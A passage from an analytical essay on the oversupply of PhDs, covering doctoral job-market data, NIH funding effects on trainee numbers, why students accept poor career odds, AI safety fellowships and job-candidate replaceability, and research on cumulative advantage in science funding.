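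But the share had fallen since 2023 in every broad field of science and engineering. It fell by 6 percentage points in the physical sciences and in mathematics and statistics, and by 5 in the biological and biomedical sciences, where only 63% had definite plans. Among graduates with plans to stay in the United States, the share taking postdocs rose by 8 points in the physical sciences, 7 in the biological and biomedical sciences and 6 in engineering. Across all subjects, 13,296 graduates had a postdoc lined up in the United States and 20,469 had another kind of job there.

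Of those other jobs, 40% were in academia and 40% in industry or business. Pielke gives the 2023 shares as 34% and 47%. A weaker market in industry seems a likelier explanation for the change than a recovery in faculty hiring, because fewer graduates had definite plans and more were taking postdocs. The academic share is also a poor measure of faculty hiring, since NCSES counts community colleges and research institutes as academia and doesn't separate tenure-track posts from temporary ones.

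The survey is limited evidence of whether graduates' jobs use their training. Some of the 30% without definite plans will have found work within weeks, and we can infer little about what a job involves from a signed contract. Graduates' later jobs and pay are better evidence, and they vary considerably by field.

Recent cuts in admissions show up in enrollment data years before they affect the number of doctorates awarded. Most people who earned doctorates in 2025 started before 2021, so the 2025 survey that The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education cited in *The Number of African American Doctorates Reaches an All-Time High* (2026) doesn't reflect the cuts. *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (NCSES, 2026) reports that 9.9% fewer full-time doctoral students started in science, engineering and health in 2025 than in 2024, although total doctoral enrollment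 rose by 0.9% because earlier, larger classes were still studying. *New US doctoral students plunge 10%* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts the fall at 16.2% among students on temporary visas and 4.4% among citizens and permanent residents. It also cites a survey in which 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026.

Smaller classes won't necessarily improve graduates' odds. Zhou's main explanation is that universities can't promise students five or six years of support when federal research money is uncertain, and the same uncertainty could make them hire fewer professors. In the engineering example, suppose the number of new PhDs fell by 10%, from 390 to 351, while the number of posts shrank by 1% a year. There would be 40 openings, enough for 11% of graduates, down from the original 13%.

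The humanities have been shrinking for longer. *New Data Shows Steep Decline in Humanities Ph.D.s in Last Decade* (Sanchez, 2026) reports a study that found 49% fewer humanities dissertations than in 2015, though NCSES counted slightly more humanities and arts doctorates in 2024 than in 2023. Universities can evidently train fewer PhDs, but science laboratories have had reason not to, since they depend on students and postdocs for much of their work.

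### What society gets from a surplus

Boothby, Milojević and colleagues, in *Consistent churn of early career researchers*, cite estimates that graduate students contribute to about a third of all research output and that principal investigators include at least one student on 60% of their papers. A student who leaves science at graduation may therefore already have produced something of value, which is missed by comparing the number of graduates with the number of faculty posts.

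Boothby and colleagues also used the publication records of 3.5 million researchers to measure how people move through American science. They counted everyone who published more than one paper, including students and postdocs, and treated each researcher's last paper as their departure. From 1990 to 2010, about 11% of researchers left each year, and 1.26 arrived for each one who left. The workforce grew by 0.11 × (1.26 − 1), or about 2.9% a year. This calculation applies the same balance of openings, departures and growth used for faculty posts to a much larger group.

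On this count, science had room each year for newcomers equal to nearly 14% of its workforce. Most of that room came from departures, and researchers were most likely to leave in their first few years. Half of the workforce had been publishing for five years or less. A field can therefore have many openings each year and still offer few new researchers a long career. Chemistry and earth and space science grew at similar rates, but 13% of chemists left each year, compared with 7% of earth and space scientists.

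To find out whether society trains too many PhDs, one would have to add the value of the research they do as students to the difference the training makes to their later work, then subtract the public cost and what they would have produced in a job instead. The ratios of graduates to posts don't measure this. Pielke argues that PhDs can do as much for the world in companies as in universities, and points out that companies need professors to train those PhDs. If each professor trained only one successor, R0 would be one, and there would be no new PhDs for companies or government laboratories to hire.

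That is a good reason to want an R0 above one, but it doesn't establish whether a country should aim for two or eight. A gain to society also doesn't mean that the graduates gained. A student who spends six years on useful research and then takes a job they could have had without the PhD has paid for part of that gain in lost earnings.

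## Why laboratories keep training more people than can stay

When a trade trains too many people, jobs get harder to find, and the surplus normally shrinks because fewer students sign up. *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014) argues that biomedical science doesn't correct itself this way. Trainees do the great majority of its research, so a laboratory that stopped training people would also lose most of its staff.

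### How training became a way to staff laboratories

The United States had a shortage of researchers after the Second World War. Vannevar Bush, whose report *Science: The Endless Frontier* shaped postwar science policy, wanted the government to pay for both research and training. According to the economist Paula Stephan in an article for Chemistry World, he wanted students to be supported mainly by fellowships and training grants, which would give them some independence, rather than by research grants. But professors soon learned to include students and postdocs in their own grant proposals. By the late 1960s, Stephan writes, PhD training in some fields was more about staffing laboratories than increasing the country's supply of researchers.

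In the mid-1970s, 50% to 60% of federally supported graduate students in the biosciences had fellowships or training grants. By the late 1990s, only 26% did. A training budget determines the number of fellowships, whereas research grants let the number of trainees follow laboratories' demand for labor.

That demand is strong because trainees are cheap. In a comment for *Nature*, quoted in the blog post *Nature on science's perverse financial incentives* (2012), Stephan estimated that postdocs earn about half to two-thirds as much as a staff scientist, a long-term employee who does research without heading a laboratory. At those rates, the salaries of two staff scientists would pay for three or four postdocs. Stephan added that laboratories can let postdocs go when budgets fall. A laboratory with more researchers also produces more papers, which help it win the next grant and hire more people.

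A laboratory pays its postdocs' salaries, but others bear much of the cost of their training. The public and the trainee have already paid for years of education, and the trainee keeps giving up better-paid work. In the 1990s, American life scientists spent a median of eight years on a PhD and nearly four more as postdocs, so many were in their mid-thirties before they earned a professional salary. The principal investigator gets several years of work from a postdoc even if that postdoc never finds a research post.

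A 2001 analysis that applied the tournament model to bioscience concluded that no single investigator or university could change the system. A laboratory that took two students instead of four would probably publish less and do worse in its next grant application, while the number of people competing for posts would barely change.

Universities also have a reason to expand. When a federal grant pays a professor's salary, the government also contributes to the university's overheads, and universities can include the cost of borrowing for new buildings in calculating that contribution. Alberts and colleagues say this encouraged medical centers to hire large numbers of faculty whose salaries depended on grants. Those faculty then needed productive laboratories to keep their jobs. *The writing on the wall* describes a feedback loop in which institutions added investigators, buildings and trainees,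 which made competition fiercer. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) grew by about 9% a year from 1970 to 1998, which made it easy to plan as if it would always keep growing.

### Who comes when local students stay away

Poor job prospects do deter students somewhat. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) compared enrollment in American biomedical graduate programs with scientists' pay and NIH funding from 1999 to 2010. When biomedical scientists' pay rose by 1% relative to other jobs for biology and chemistry graduates, about 3.4% more students enrolled. But students responded to pay in the year they started, and the job market could be very different when they finished more than five years later.

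Blume-Kohout and Clack also found that each additional student place the NIH funded brought in about one additional new student that same year. Enrollment wouldn't have risen that much if universities had just used the money to replace other support. A dozen yearly observations can't establish the exact size of either effect, but they suggest that the market signal is weak because a new grant creates places immediately, while bad news about the jobs students will face arrives years after they enroll.

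Laboratories can also recruit from abroad. The 2001 analysis found that when American candidates lost interest, investigators and departments searched overseas or lowered their standards. Between 1989 and 1998, the share of American bioscience PhDs that went to foreign citizens rose from 19.8% to 26.2%, although career prospects were poor. Someone from a country with few research jobs has worse alternatives, and may sensibly accept odds that an American with an offer from industry would refuse. Laboratories can then fill their places without improving the pay or the odds.

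More recent figures fit this account. According to NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows*, American universities had a record 69,877 postdocs in science, engineering and health in 2024, 6.4% more than in 2020. The number who were citizens or permanent residents fell by 2.5% over the same period, so all the growth came from people on temporary visas, who made up 58.3% of the total. The figures don't show why fewer citizens and permanent residents held these jobs.

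### The doubling of the NIH budget

The NIH budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then nearly stopped growing. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) treats the increase as a natural experiment because few people in the field had expected so much money so quickly. After adjusting for the rising cost of research, *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) estimates that the budget grew 66% and then fell 10.9% by 2007.

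Laboratories used the money to take on more trainees. Admissions to biomedical PhD programs rose by 23% in five years, and the number of postdocs in the biological sciences rose by 18%. Much of the increase in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had earned their PhDs abroad.

The evidence on permanent posts is less clear. Freeman and Van Reenen write that the number of principal investigators barely changed, but they also report 13% growth in senior life science faculty. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports a 48% rise in medical schools' PhD faculty between 1993 and 2004. That period includes several years before the doubling, and the count may include many people whose salaries depended on grants. Faculty numbers fell by 1% between 2004 and 2006.

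The doubling created posts as well as trainees. If postdocs grew by 18% and senior faculty by 13%, the ratio of postdocs to senior faculty rose by only about 4%. It had risen much more beforehand, from 0.54 postdocs per tenured life science professor in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999. The new money enlarged a system that was already out of balance without correcting the imbalance.

The clearest effect was on competition for grants. Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for R01s, the standard NIH grants to individual scientists and their teams, give these totals:

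| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

While the NIH budget was growing, applications rose about as fast as awards, so the success rate did not improve. By 2006, the NIH was receiving 43% more applications than in 1998 and making 3% fewer awards, partly because the average grant had grown by 23% after inflation. By 2014, the success rate was in the low teens, according to Alberts and colleagues. They argue that the system has no built-in way to limit its growth, and that any increase in funding soon creates a need for a larger increase.

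Success rates exaggerate the damage somewhat because they count proposals rather than people. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied more often, and by 2007 successful applicants were submitting roughly two proposals per award. The share of scientists who eventually won funding will therefore have fallen less than the success rate per proposal.

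Young scientists suffer most from a freeze. Freeman and Van Reenen compare hiring newcomers to a company's investment in machinery, which surges during an expansion and drops once the company reaches its target size. Openings likewise shrink when growth stops, even if nobody cuts a post, as in the earlier calculation of faculty openings. Setting up five laboratories at once is also likely to be more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. Freeman and Van Reenen conclude that steady growth would have reached the same size with less waste.

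The extra money may not have bought much extra research either. Hur and colleagues used national surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003 to compare postdocs who had earned their PhDs in the US. They found that postdocs stayed in their posts longer after the budget rose but didn't publish significantly more. US citizens in particular stayed longer without publishing more, while foreign scientists with green cards did publish more. The surveys miss postdocs who trained abroad, who were a large part of the growth. And even if each postdoc produces the same amount, more postdocs produce more research in total. But the number of American biomedical papers grew at about the same steady rate after 1999 as before, even though the budget doubled.

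### What happened when grants became scarce

Cuts since 2025 have tested whether the mechanism also works in reverse. *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants* (Knott, 2026) reports that the NIH awarded nearly 12% fewer grants in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before President Trump took office. The NIH spent its whole research budget in both 2025 and 2026, but universities often didn't know until late in the year which projects it would fund. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) links the disruption to smaller graduate programs.

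Some universities responded within weeks. UMass Chan Medical School withdrew several dozen provisional PhD offers in March 2025 to protect its current students and avoid admitting people who might not have a good opportunity to do dissertation research, according to its *fall 2025 applicant information*. Becker's Hospital Review's *PhD programs shrink amid federal spending cuts* cites a *Nature* survey in which 40 of 45 biology programs had reduced their PhD classes or planned to. A survey of 50 program directors in The Transmitter's *Amid uncertainty, U.S. graduate neuroscience programs adapt* (2026) found that securing laboratories for new students was a major concern.

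American doctoral enrollment in science, engineering and health reached a record 312,148 in 2024, despite decades of warnings about the shortage of faculty posts. The number of new full-time doctoral students fell by 9.9% only when grants became uncertain. Visa problems contributed to the fall, but the contrast is good evidence that intake follows research money much more closely than graduates' job prospects.

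The decline wasn't universal. Wosen reports in *Enrollment in biomedical degree programs rose last fall despite funding turmoil* that enrollment increased in autumn 2025, and expects 2026 to be a better test of the cuts. Mulvey and Owens (2026) found in *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions* that physics departments with PhD programs had 8% fewer first-year graduate students in 2025. Of the 81 of those departments that answered a survey about 2026, 55% had made fewer offers to foreign applicants, while offers to Americans were about as likely to rise as to fall. Although laboratories had replaced Americans with foreigners when money was plentiful, physics departments don't seem to be reversing that now that it's scarce.

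### The case for training people this way

Cheap laboratory labor saves money for taxpayers as well as principal investigators. Even the economists who criticized the bioscience tournament in 2001 accepted that funding agencies got good research at low cost. Students have to learn research by doing it, and the research they do may itself be valuable. In Undark's *The Uncertain and Shifting Future of Ph.D.s in Science*, Donna Ginther, who studies scientific labor markets, warns that fewer PhD students will immediately mean less science. Daniel Larremore, a computer scientist who studies academic jobs, tells Undark that universities overproduce PhDs for academia but probably not for the economy.

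Trainees may benefit too. Postdocs can do research full-time without a professor's other duties, and Hur and colleagues cite a study in which spending up to three years as a postdoc improved the chances of a prestigious academic career. That finding gives less support for a fifth or sixth year. Siddhartha Roy, whose estimates of engineers' odds appear earlier, told Undark that a master's degree is more than enough for most non-academic jobs.

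Whether trainee labor is efficient depends on what else the same money could buy. Stephan points out that good research can be done without trainees, although good training needs a research environment. Staff scientists cost more, and some investigators suspect they would be less creative or hardworking than trainees. But Alberts and colleagues reply that beginners take a long time to become productive, and that a laboratory has to start over with a new one whenever an experienced trainee leaves. Neither they nor the defenders in Undark estimate how these disadvantages balance.

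The defense gives good reasons to train scientists by having them do research, but it doesn't explain why laboratories' need for staff should determine how many people train.

### Who gains from an AI safety fellow's work

A fellow can cost an AI safety mentor even less than a postdoc costs a principal investigator. MATS covers its fellows' costs from donations, so the mentor gets about twelve weeks of research help, and perhaps a paper, without paying for it. If money were the only limit, mentors would have every reason to take as many fellows as possible.

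Mentors' time is the tighter limit. New fellows need a suitable project and someone to check their work, and a twelve-week program may be nearly over by the time they're fully useful. A principal investigator can build a larger group by having postdocs supervise students, but many mentors have nobody to supervise fellows for them. A principal investigator's next grant also depends partly on what trainees produce, whereas a researcher at an AI company gets the same salary with two fellows as with six, and the company may prefer that the researcher spend the time on its own projects.

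Some mentors are closer to the academic case. Professors who take fellows still need papers for their grants, and leaders of small nonprofits need results to show their funders. MATS extensions make fellows more valuable because the mentor keeps someone who already knows the work. Company programs also resemble laboratories, since Anthropic pays its fellows and chooses research questions that matter to it, but Anthropic can also hire good fellows permanently. A company would be copying the academic arrangement if it kept using new fellows for work it would otherwise pay staff to do, but a few months of a beginner's time doesn't seem a very attractive substitute.

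The organizations that run fellowships have a stronger reason to overexpand than most mentors do. MATS exists to relieve a shortage of researchers, depends on donors who share that aim, and has been expanding. If its staff decided that the field had enough junior people, they would be arguing for a smaller organization. Programs' own claims of a shortage therefore deserve some caution, though this incentive isn't evidence that any program has grown too much.

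Unlike principal investigators, the programs also have a reason to care where their trainees end up. MATS advertises the share of its alumni who work in the field, and that share would eventually fall if it trained people much faster than employers hired them. By contrast, none of ten leading biology departments could provide job placement data when the economists asked in 2001. A placement rate is an imperfect check, because a program can keep it high by choosing people who would have found jobs anyway.

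A funding slowdown could hurt newcomers to AI safety even more than it hurt those in biomedicine, because more of the openings in AI safety come from growth. But AI safety fellowships last months, so programs could shrink their next cohort almost immediately, whereas a biology department that cut admissions would keep graduating its earlier, larger classes for five or six years.

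## Why people enter careers with poor odds

Laboratories can keep training too many people only if enough people accept the places. People might accept poor odds for any of four reasons. All four can be true of the same person, but they differ in what should change people's decisions:

| Explanation | What should change people's decisions |
|---|---|
| They overestimate their chances | Accurate figures on how many people succeed |
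| They like a small chance of a very large reward | A smaller top prize, even if the average reward stays the same |
| They enjoy the work | Similar work in a job with better odds |
| They have good alternatives if they fail | A higher cost of trying, or worse jobs for those who fail |

Only the overestimate is clearly a mistake.

### What chemistry students believed

The best test of mistaken beliefs as an explanation is an experiment with PhD students at 56 American chemistry departments, described in *Chasing the academic dream* (Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj, 2022). About 15% of the invited students, 1,330 in all, answered the first survey, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Biased Beliefs and Entry into Scientific Careers* (2021). On average, they put their own chance of a tenure-track post at a research-intensive American university at 24%, when the historical rate was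 about 5%.

The students gave their classmates almost the same chance as themselves, 24.5%, so most of their error seems to have been about the job market rather than their own talent. Fewer than 30% put their classmates' chances at 10% or less, and 45% put them above 20%. First-year students rated their own chances about 10 percentage points higher than students in their fourth year or beyond did, and foreign students were about 8 points more optimistic than Americans.

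Nobody can check the job forecasts yet, but the students also estimated their chances of publishing as first author in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell* before finishing the PhD. Their estimates added up to about 310 such papers, while past rates implied six or seven. According to UMass Amherst, where Ganguli works, fewer than 1% of the students had published one four years later. Among those who had given themselves at least an even chance, 4.6% had, which was better than the rest but far below what they expected.

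### What accurate odds changed

After the survey, Ganguli and colleagues grouped departments of similar rank and randomly chose some to have their students sent a link to a website of placement rates. The rates were below 10% for every department. At least 35% of the students who got the link visited the site.

A year later, these students had lowered their estimates of their own chances by about 3.8 percentage points more than students without the link, and the most optimistic had lowered theirs the most. The link did not change their estimates of their classmates' chances, even though the website was about those chances. It also made faculty posts slightly more attractive to them. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that learning how hard the posts were to get may have added to their appeal.

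To see whether careers changed too, the economists looked up 455 students who had expected to graduate by 2020. About a third had started a postdoc. The share was 2.5 percentage points higher among students who got the link, a difference well within the margin of error.

This null result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The estimate is consistent with anything from a 7-point fall in postdocs to a 12-point rise, and there was little reason to expect a large fall. In the first survey, students who put their classmates' chances 10 points higher rated their own likelihood of doing a postdoc only about 2 points higher. If optimism caused the whole difference, and beliefs about one's own chances worked the same way, a 3.8-point correction would lower the likelihood by about 0.8 points. Correcting the whole error, from 24.5% to 5%, would lower it by about 4 points, from an average of 54%. On this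 rough calculation, mistaken beliefs about the odds explain only a little of the demand for postdocs. The experiment also studied people who were already doing PhDs, so it provides little evidence about why they started.

Information about other careers may matter more. In a 2020 draft, Ganguli and colleagues also reported on students who got a link to profiles of working chemists, including people in industry and government. These students became less interested in a postdoc and more interested in government research, but their careers hadn't changed two years later.

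### Why students plan postdocs

Sauermann and Roach (2016) surveyed 5,928 PhD students at 39 American universities in 2010 and followed up in 2013. In the life sciences, 79% of students planned a postdoc. Their plans were not systematically related to how many jobs they thought were available, but depended strongly on how many years of postdoc training they thought their preferred job required. Among life science students, 78% believed that even a research job in industry required at least a year of postdoc training.

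Scarce jobs can increase demand for postdoc positions if candidates respond to tougher competition by training for longer. Other people take postdocs without having planned to, and the reason they gave most often was difficulty finding another job. Students who had thought hard about their careers were less likely to plan a postdoc. Only 4% of life science postdocs felt a severe lack of information about academic research careers, compared with 34% for research in established companies and 44% for careers outside research.

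Advisers may reinforce students' tendency to pursue research careers despite poor odds. In *The Changing Landscape of Doctoral Education in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics*, 34% of PhD students ranked a research career highest for themselves, but 79% thought their adviser would rank it highest for them. *Science PhD Career Preferences* (Sauermann and Roach, 2012) found that departments encouraged academic research more than any other career, even in chemistry, where industry jobs are common.

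The 2016 survey seems to contradict the chemistry experiment about whether young scientists know their odds. On average, respondents estimated that 14.75% of life science PhDs held a tenure-track post five years after graduating, close to the official figure at the time of 14.3%. The survey question covered all tenure-track posts rather than only those at research-intensive universities, which might explain the difference. But it is more likely that people learn the odds as their careers progress.

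In *The declining interest in an academic career*, Roach and Sauermann (2017) surveyed 854 PhD students early in the degree and again three years later. At first, the students gave PhDs in their field a 49% chance of being able to get a faculty post. Three years later, those who still wanted an academic career put it at 34%, and those who had lost interest put it at 29%. By the time students had a more realistic idea of the odds, they had spent several years on the degree.

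### Why some students lose interest

Of those 854 students, 80% began the PhD interested in an academic research career. By the second survey, 55% of the whole group were still interested, 25% had lost interest, and 5% had become interested.

The students who lost interest in becoming professors had changed their minds about the work itself. The share of them interested in basic research fell from 87% to 53%, while it stayed at 92% among those who still wanted to be professors. The students who lost interest also came to care less about freedom to choose their own projects, and their confidence in their research ability stayed flat while the other group's rose. Both groups had become much more pessimistic about jobs, so bad news about jobs doesn't explain the difference well.

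Discouragement may still play a part. The survey asked students to set job availability aside, which is hard to do. Students who feel less able than their classmates may be reacting to their own odds rather than the field's. People may also adjust their memories to fit what happened. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience*, people who had left academic research recalled already preferring their current type of job by the end of the PhD.

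Some students also become interested in academic research during the PhD. *The National Longitudinal Study of Young Life Scientists* found that 42 students wanted a career in it when they started and 39 did when they graduated, but only 11 of the 39 had wanted one throughout. Nearly half of the 39 had started with little or no intention of pursuing one. In this small sample, about as many students gained interest during the PhD as lost it.

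### Long shots in tennis

Someone can dislike risk and still like a long shot. Suppose one career pays $130,000 a year to one person in ten and $30,000 to everyone else, while another pays $70,000 or $10,000 with equal probability. Both pay $40,000 on average, with the same variance. But the pay in the career with the $130,000 prize is skewed to the right, meaning that its extreme results are good ones. Economists approximate the expected utility of an uncertain income w, with mean w̄, as

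E[u(w)] ≈ u(w̄) + ½u″(w̄) × variance + ⅙u‴(w̄) × E[(w − w̄)³]

The last term measures skewness. A person with negative u″ and positive u‴ dislikes variance but likes skewness. Many standard utility functions have both properties, so a taste for skewed rewards needn't be irrational. In the example, choosing the skewed rewards also avoids any chance of having to live on $10,000.

In *Career Lotto*, Grove, Jetter and Papps (2018) tested whether tennis players are drawn to skewed prize money, which offers a small chance of very large winnings. They studied 13,447 players whose rankings they could follow from age 13. They used each teenager's ranking to estimate the range of prize money the player might win over a career, then checked whether the player was still competing the next year. They compared players with themselves at different ages, so fixed differences in talent or family wealth couldn't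 explain the result. They estimate that if prize money had the same average and variance but no skew, men would have been 23% less likely to continue and women 5% less likely.

The published version, *Career lotto?* (2021), gives much smaller figures of 7.2% for men and 2.6% for women. These are for a fall in skewness to the level of the overall American labor market, instead of to zero as in the draft. The published analysis also controls for the conditions each age group faced in a given year, which may explain part of the difference between the two versions, so the later figures are safer to use. In the draft, the effect for women disappeared once the economists subtracted the costs of competing.

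Grove and colleagues couldn't tell whether players liked long shots or overestimated their chances. A teenager who sees Roger Federer win more money might keep playing for either reason. It is also doubtful that the finding applies to science, because professors' salaries are less skewed than tennis prizes, although scientific fame may be just as skewed. In the draft, prize skewness had much less influence on players over 20, and most people considering a postdoc are well past that age.

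### Enjoyment and a reasonable gamble

Scientists seem willing to accept lower pay to do research. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) used data on postdoctoral biologists who each had several job offers at once. Among offers to the same person, the more scientific jobs paid less, even among jobs outside universities. Comparing pay between different people makes this tradeoff hard to see, because the most able scientists can get both higher salaries and more scientific freedom.

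Enjoyment of research explains why people accept low pay better than it explains why they accept poor odds, since someone who loves research might also be happy doing it in a company. But enjoyment does make failure less of a loss, because three years spent on interesting problems aren't wasted just because no professorship follows.

The odds may also be better than 5% for those who take the gamble. About a third of chemistry PhDs do a postdoc, and almost nobody becomes a research professor without one. If 5% of all graduates get such a post, about 15% of postdocs do. Ganguli and colleagues cite an estimate that three years as a postdoc instead of in industry cost about $60,000 in lost pay in 2012. At odds of 15%, a chemist would break even if a professorship were worth $400,000 more than the alternative, or about $13,000 a year over 30 years. Plenty of people might value academic freedom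 that highly. The gamble is worse if the postdoc lasts six years or hurts the person's later prospects in industry.

### What aspiring AI safety researchers expect

No published survey seems to have asked aspiring AI safety researchers to estimate their chances of getting a job in the field, so there is no evidence on whether they are overoptimistic. The existing surveys are about plans and obstacles. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel…* covers 20 people who hoped to work in AI safety and 17 who already did, and asks how far a lack of mentors or well-paid local jobs had held them back. In one survey that *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* summarizes, most of the 61 respondents planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship after an introductory course. Fellowships could easily collect the missing evidence by asking applicants to estimate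 their chances and checking a few years later how many got jobs in the field.

### Taking the gamble for other people

Many people who want to work in AI safety hope to reduce a danger to everyone, so they may accept a gamble that is bad for them personally. Suppose 20 equally promising people compete for one research post, and trying costs each of them $60,000 in lost pay. If the post is worth $200,000 more to the winner than their next-best job, a 5% chance of getting it is worth only $10,000 to each candidate. But if one in ten people in such posts does work worth $30 million to the world and the others achieve nothing, the post is worth $3 million to the world on average, and a 5% chance of filling it is worth $150,000. Trying costs each candidate more than they can expect to gain, but seems worthwhile for the world.

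But someone else would have filled the post. If the runner-up would have been 95% as good, the winner adds only $150,000 of the $3 million, and a 5% chance of adding that is worth $7,500. Counting the winner's personal gain doesn't make the attempt worthwhile, because the runner-up loses a similar amount. The $60,000 would be justified only if the runner-up would have been less than 60% as good.

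80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) points out that how likely that is depends on how much applicants differ. If ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of 20 applicants averages about 95 and the second-best about 90, so the runner-up is indeed 95% as good. If ability instead follows a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, in which the share of people above level x is proportional to 1/x^α, the runner-up is on average (α − 1)/α as good as the winner, however many people apply. With α = 2, that's half as good. The winner then adds $1.5 million, so the 5% chance is worth $75,000, enough to justify the attempt. This assumes the employer can tell who is best. If it can't, the person it hires will have a smaller lead, or none.

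The little evidence on the size of the gap comes mostly from organizations in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has supported much of AI safety. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…* describes surveys from 2017 and 2018 in which a typical leader would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, even though these organizations sometimes turned away applicants who seemed qualified. When a later survey asked about the gap between the first and second choices, the median answer was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff, well below the $1.2 million that the example requires. But one recruiter in the movement guessed that the best candidate might be twice as valuable as the next. The recruiter also said the gap was so large that some jobs had gone unfilled, and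 a person who takes a job that would otherwise stay empty doesn't displace anyone.

The runner-up may also find another safety job, in which case the field loses less than the example implies. An altruist who takes all this into account would be less willing to enter than the contestants in Frank's model of overcrowding. In the earlier example, four altruists would have entered instead of 19.

The time and money needed to try matter as much as the odds. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, by someone who was rejected for safety jobs and later helped hire at Apollo Research, reports that many rejected applications were strong, but the people hired always seemed a clearly better fit. It advises people to adjust their expectations but still apply. If an applicant has a 5% chance of being hired and would be worth $50,000 more to the employer than the next-best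 candidate, the application is worth about $2,500 to the employer. That easily justifies a day or two of work, but not a year of preparing without pay.

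## How early success brings later success

If each win makes the next more likely, small differences in early luck can grow into large differences between careers. Someone who loses one competition through bad luck is then less likely to make up for it in the next than if every competition started afresh.

*The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the sociologist Robert Merton, draws on interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for joint papers and for discoveries that a lesser-known scientist also made independently. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. In one of Merton's examples, a committee rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh as the work of a crank when his name was missing from the manuscript, then found merit in it after learning who had written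 it.

The broader process is cumulative advantage, in which earlier recognition itself makes later recognition more likely. Recognition changes how people judge a scientist's work and brings money, equipment and good students, which can improve the work. Merton wrote in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that the gaps between scientists widen until other processes dampen them.

Ability also makes success persist. A scientist may win one grant at 30 and another at 40 because of the same talent. Merton reported that 34 of 55 American Nobel laureates had worked under other laureates when they were young. Their mentors may have advanced their careers, but the figure would be the same if laureates had simply picked the most promising students.

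### Comparing people on either side of a line

Merton also pointed out that the French Academy has only 40 seats, so people as talented as its members will always be left out. It never admitted Descartes, Molière or Proust. Any competition with a fixed number of places has the same problem, but researchers can use the cutoff to separate the effects of cumulative advantage from those of ability.

If a funder scores 100 proposals and pays for the best 20, the 20th and 21st are probably about equally good, and other reviewers might have reversed their order. If, over many such competitions, people just above the cutoff have much better careers than people just below it, ability is an unlikely explanation. Economists use this method, called regression discontinuity, to look for a sudden jump in later success at the cutoff, where ability should change only gradually. It measures the effect of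 winning on people near the cutoff, which may differ from the effect on the strongest applicants.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied the method to a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhDs. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two applicants just below them:

| | Narrowly missed | Narrowly won |
|---|---|---|
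| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After four years, narrow winners had received about €40,000 more in later grants than narrow losers, and after eight years €180,000 more. Applicants ranked next to each other elsewhere in the ranking had similar later success, which suggests that the first grant caused the difference. But €180,000 was only 40% of the gap in later funding between the best and worst applicants, so the committees' rankings still predicted a good deal about later funding.

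The first grant didn't lead to more publications or citations, so those measures don't explain the later success. Part of the explanation is that many people who narrowly missed never applied for the next grant, although most were still in Dutch academia. Among those who applied, 25% of the near misses and 44% of the narrow winners succeeded. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. By this calculation, applying less often explains about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. The earlier grant may also have impressed reviewers or given winners time to write better proposals. The success rates can't show whether either happened, because different kinds of people may have chosen to apply from each group.

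Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America, and found a much smaller effect. Among applicants near the line, 20% of those who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 18% of those who missed, and chance could explain the difference. The results varied widely. At Luxembourg's national fund the figures were 46% and 14%, while at Canada's health research agency early winners were less likely to win later funding than those who had missed.

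Traag and colleagues also modeled all 109,624 applications. They estimated that 36% of funded applicants of average quality would apply again within five years, compared with 29% of unfunded ones. Earlier funding didn't consistently improve review scores. Most of these programs had no strict cutoff, and the data didn't show whether people applied to other funders, so the comparison is less clean than the Dutch one. Still, it suggests that the Dutch figures are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect, and that much of the effect comes from unfunded applicants giving up.

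### What prestige does to papers already in print

A grant provides prestige, time and money together. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) isolated the effect of prestige by studying papers that scientists had published before being appointed investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research foundation. The appointment is an honor that comes with a large budget, but the budget could not have improved papers that were already in print.

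Azoulay and colleagues paired 3,636 of these papers with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes but not the appointment. The papers in each pair came out in the same journal and year, and were cited at almost the same rate until the appointment. If the appointed scientist's paper was cited more often afterward, the most likely reason was the author's new status.

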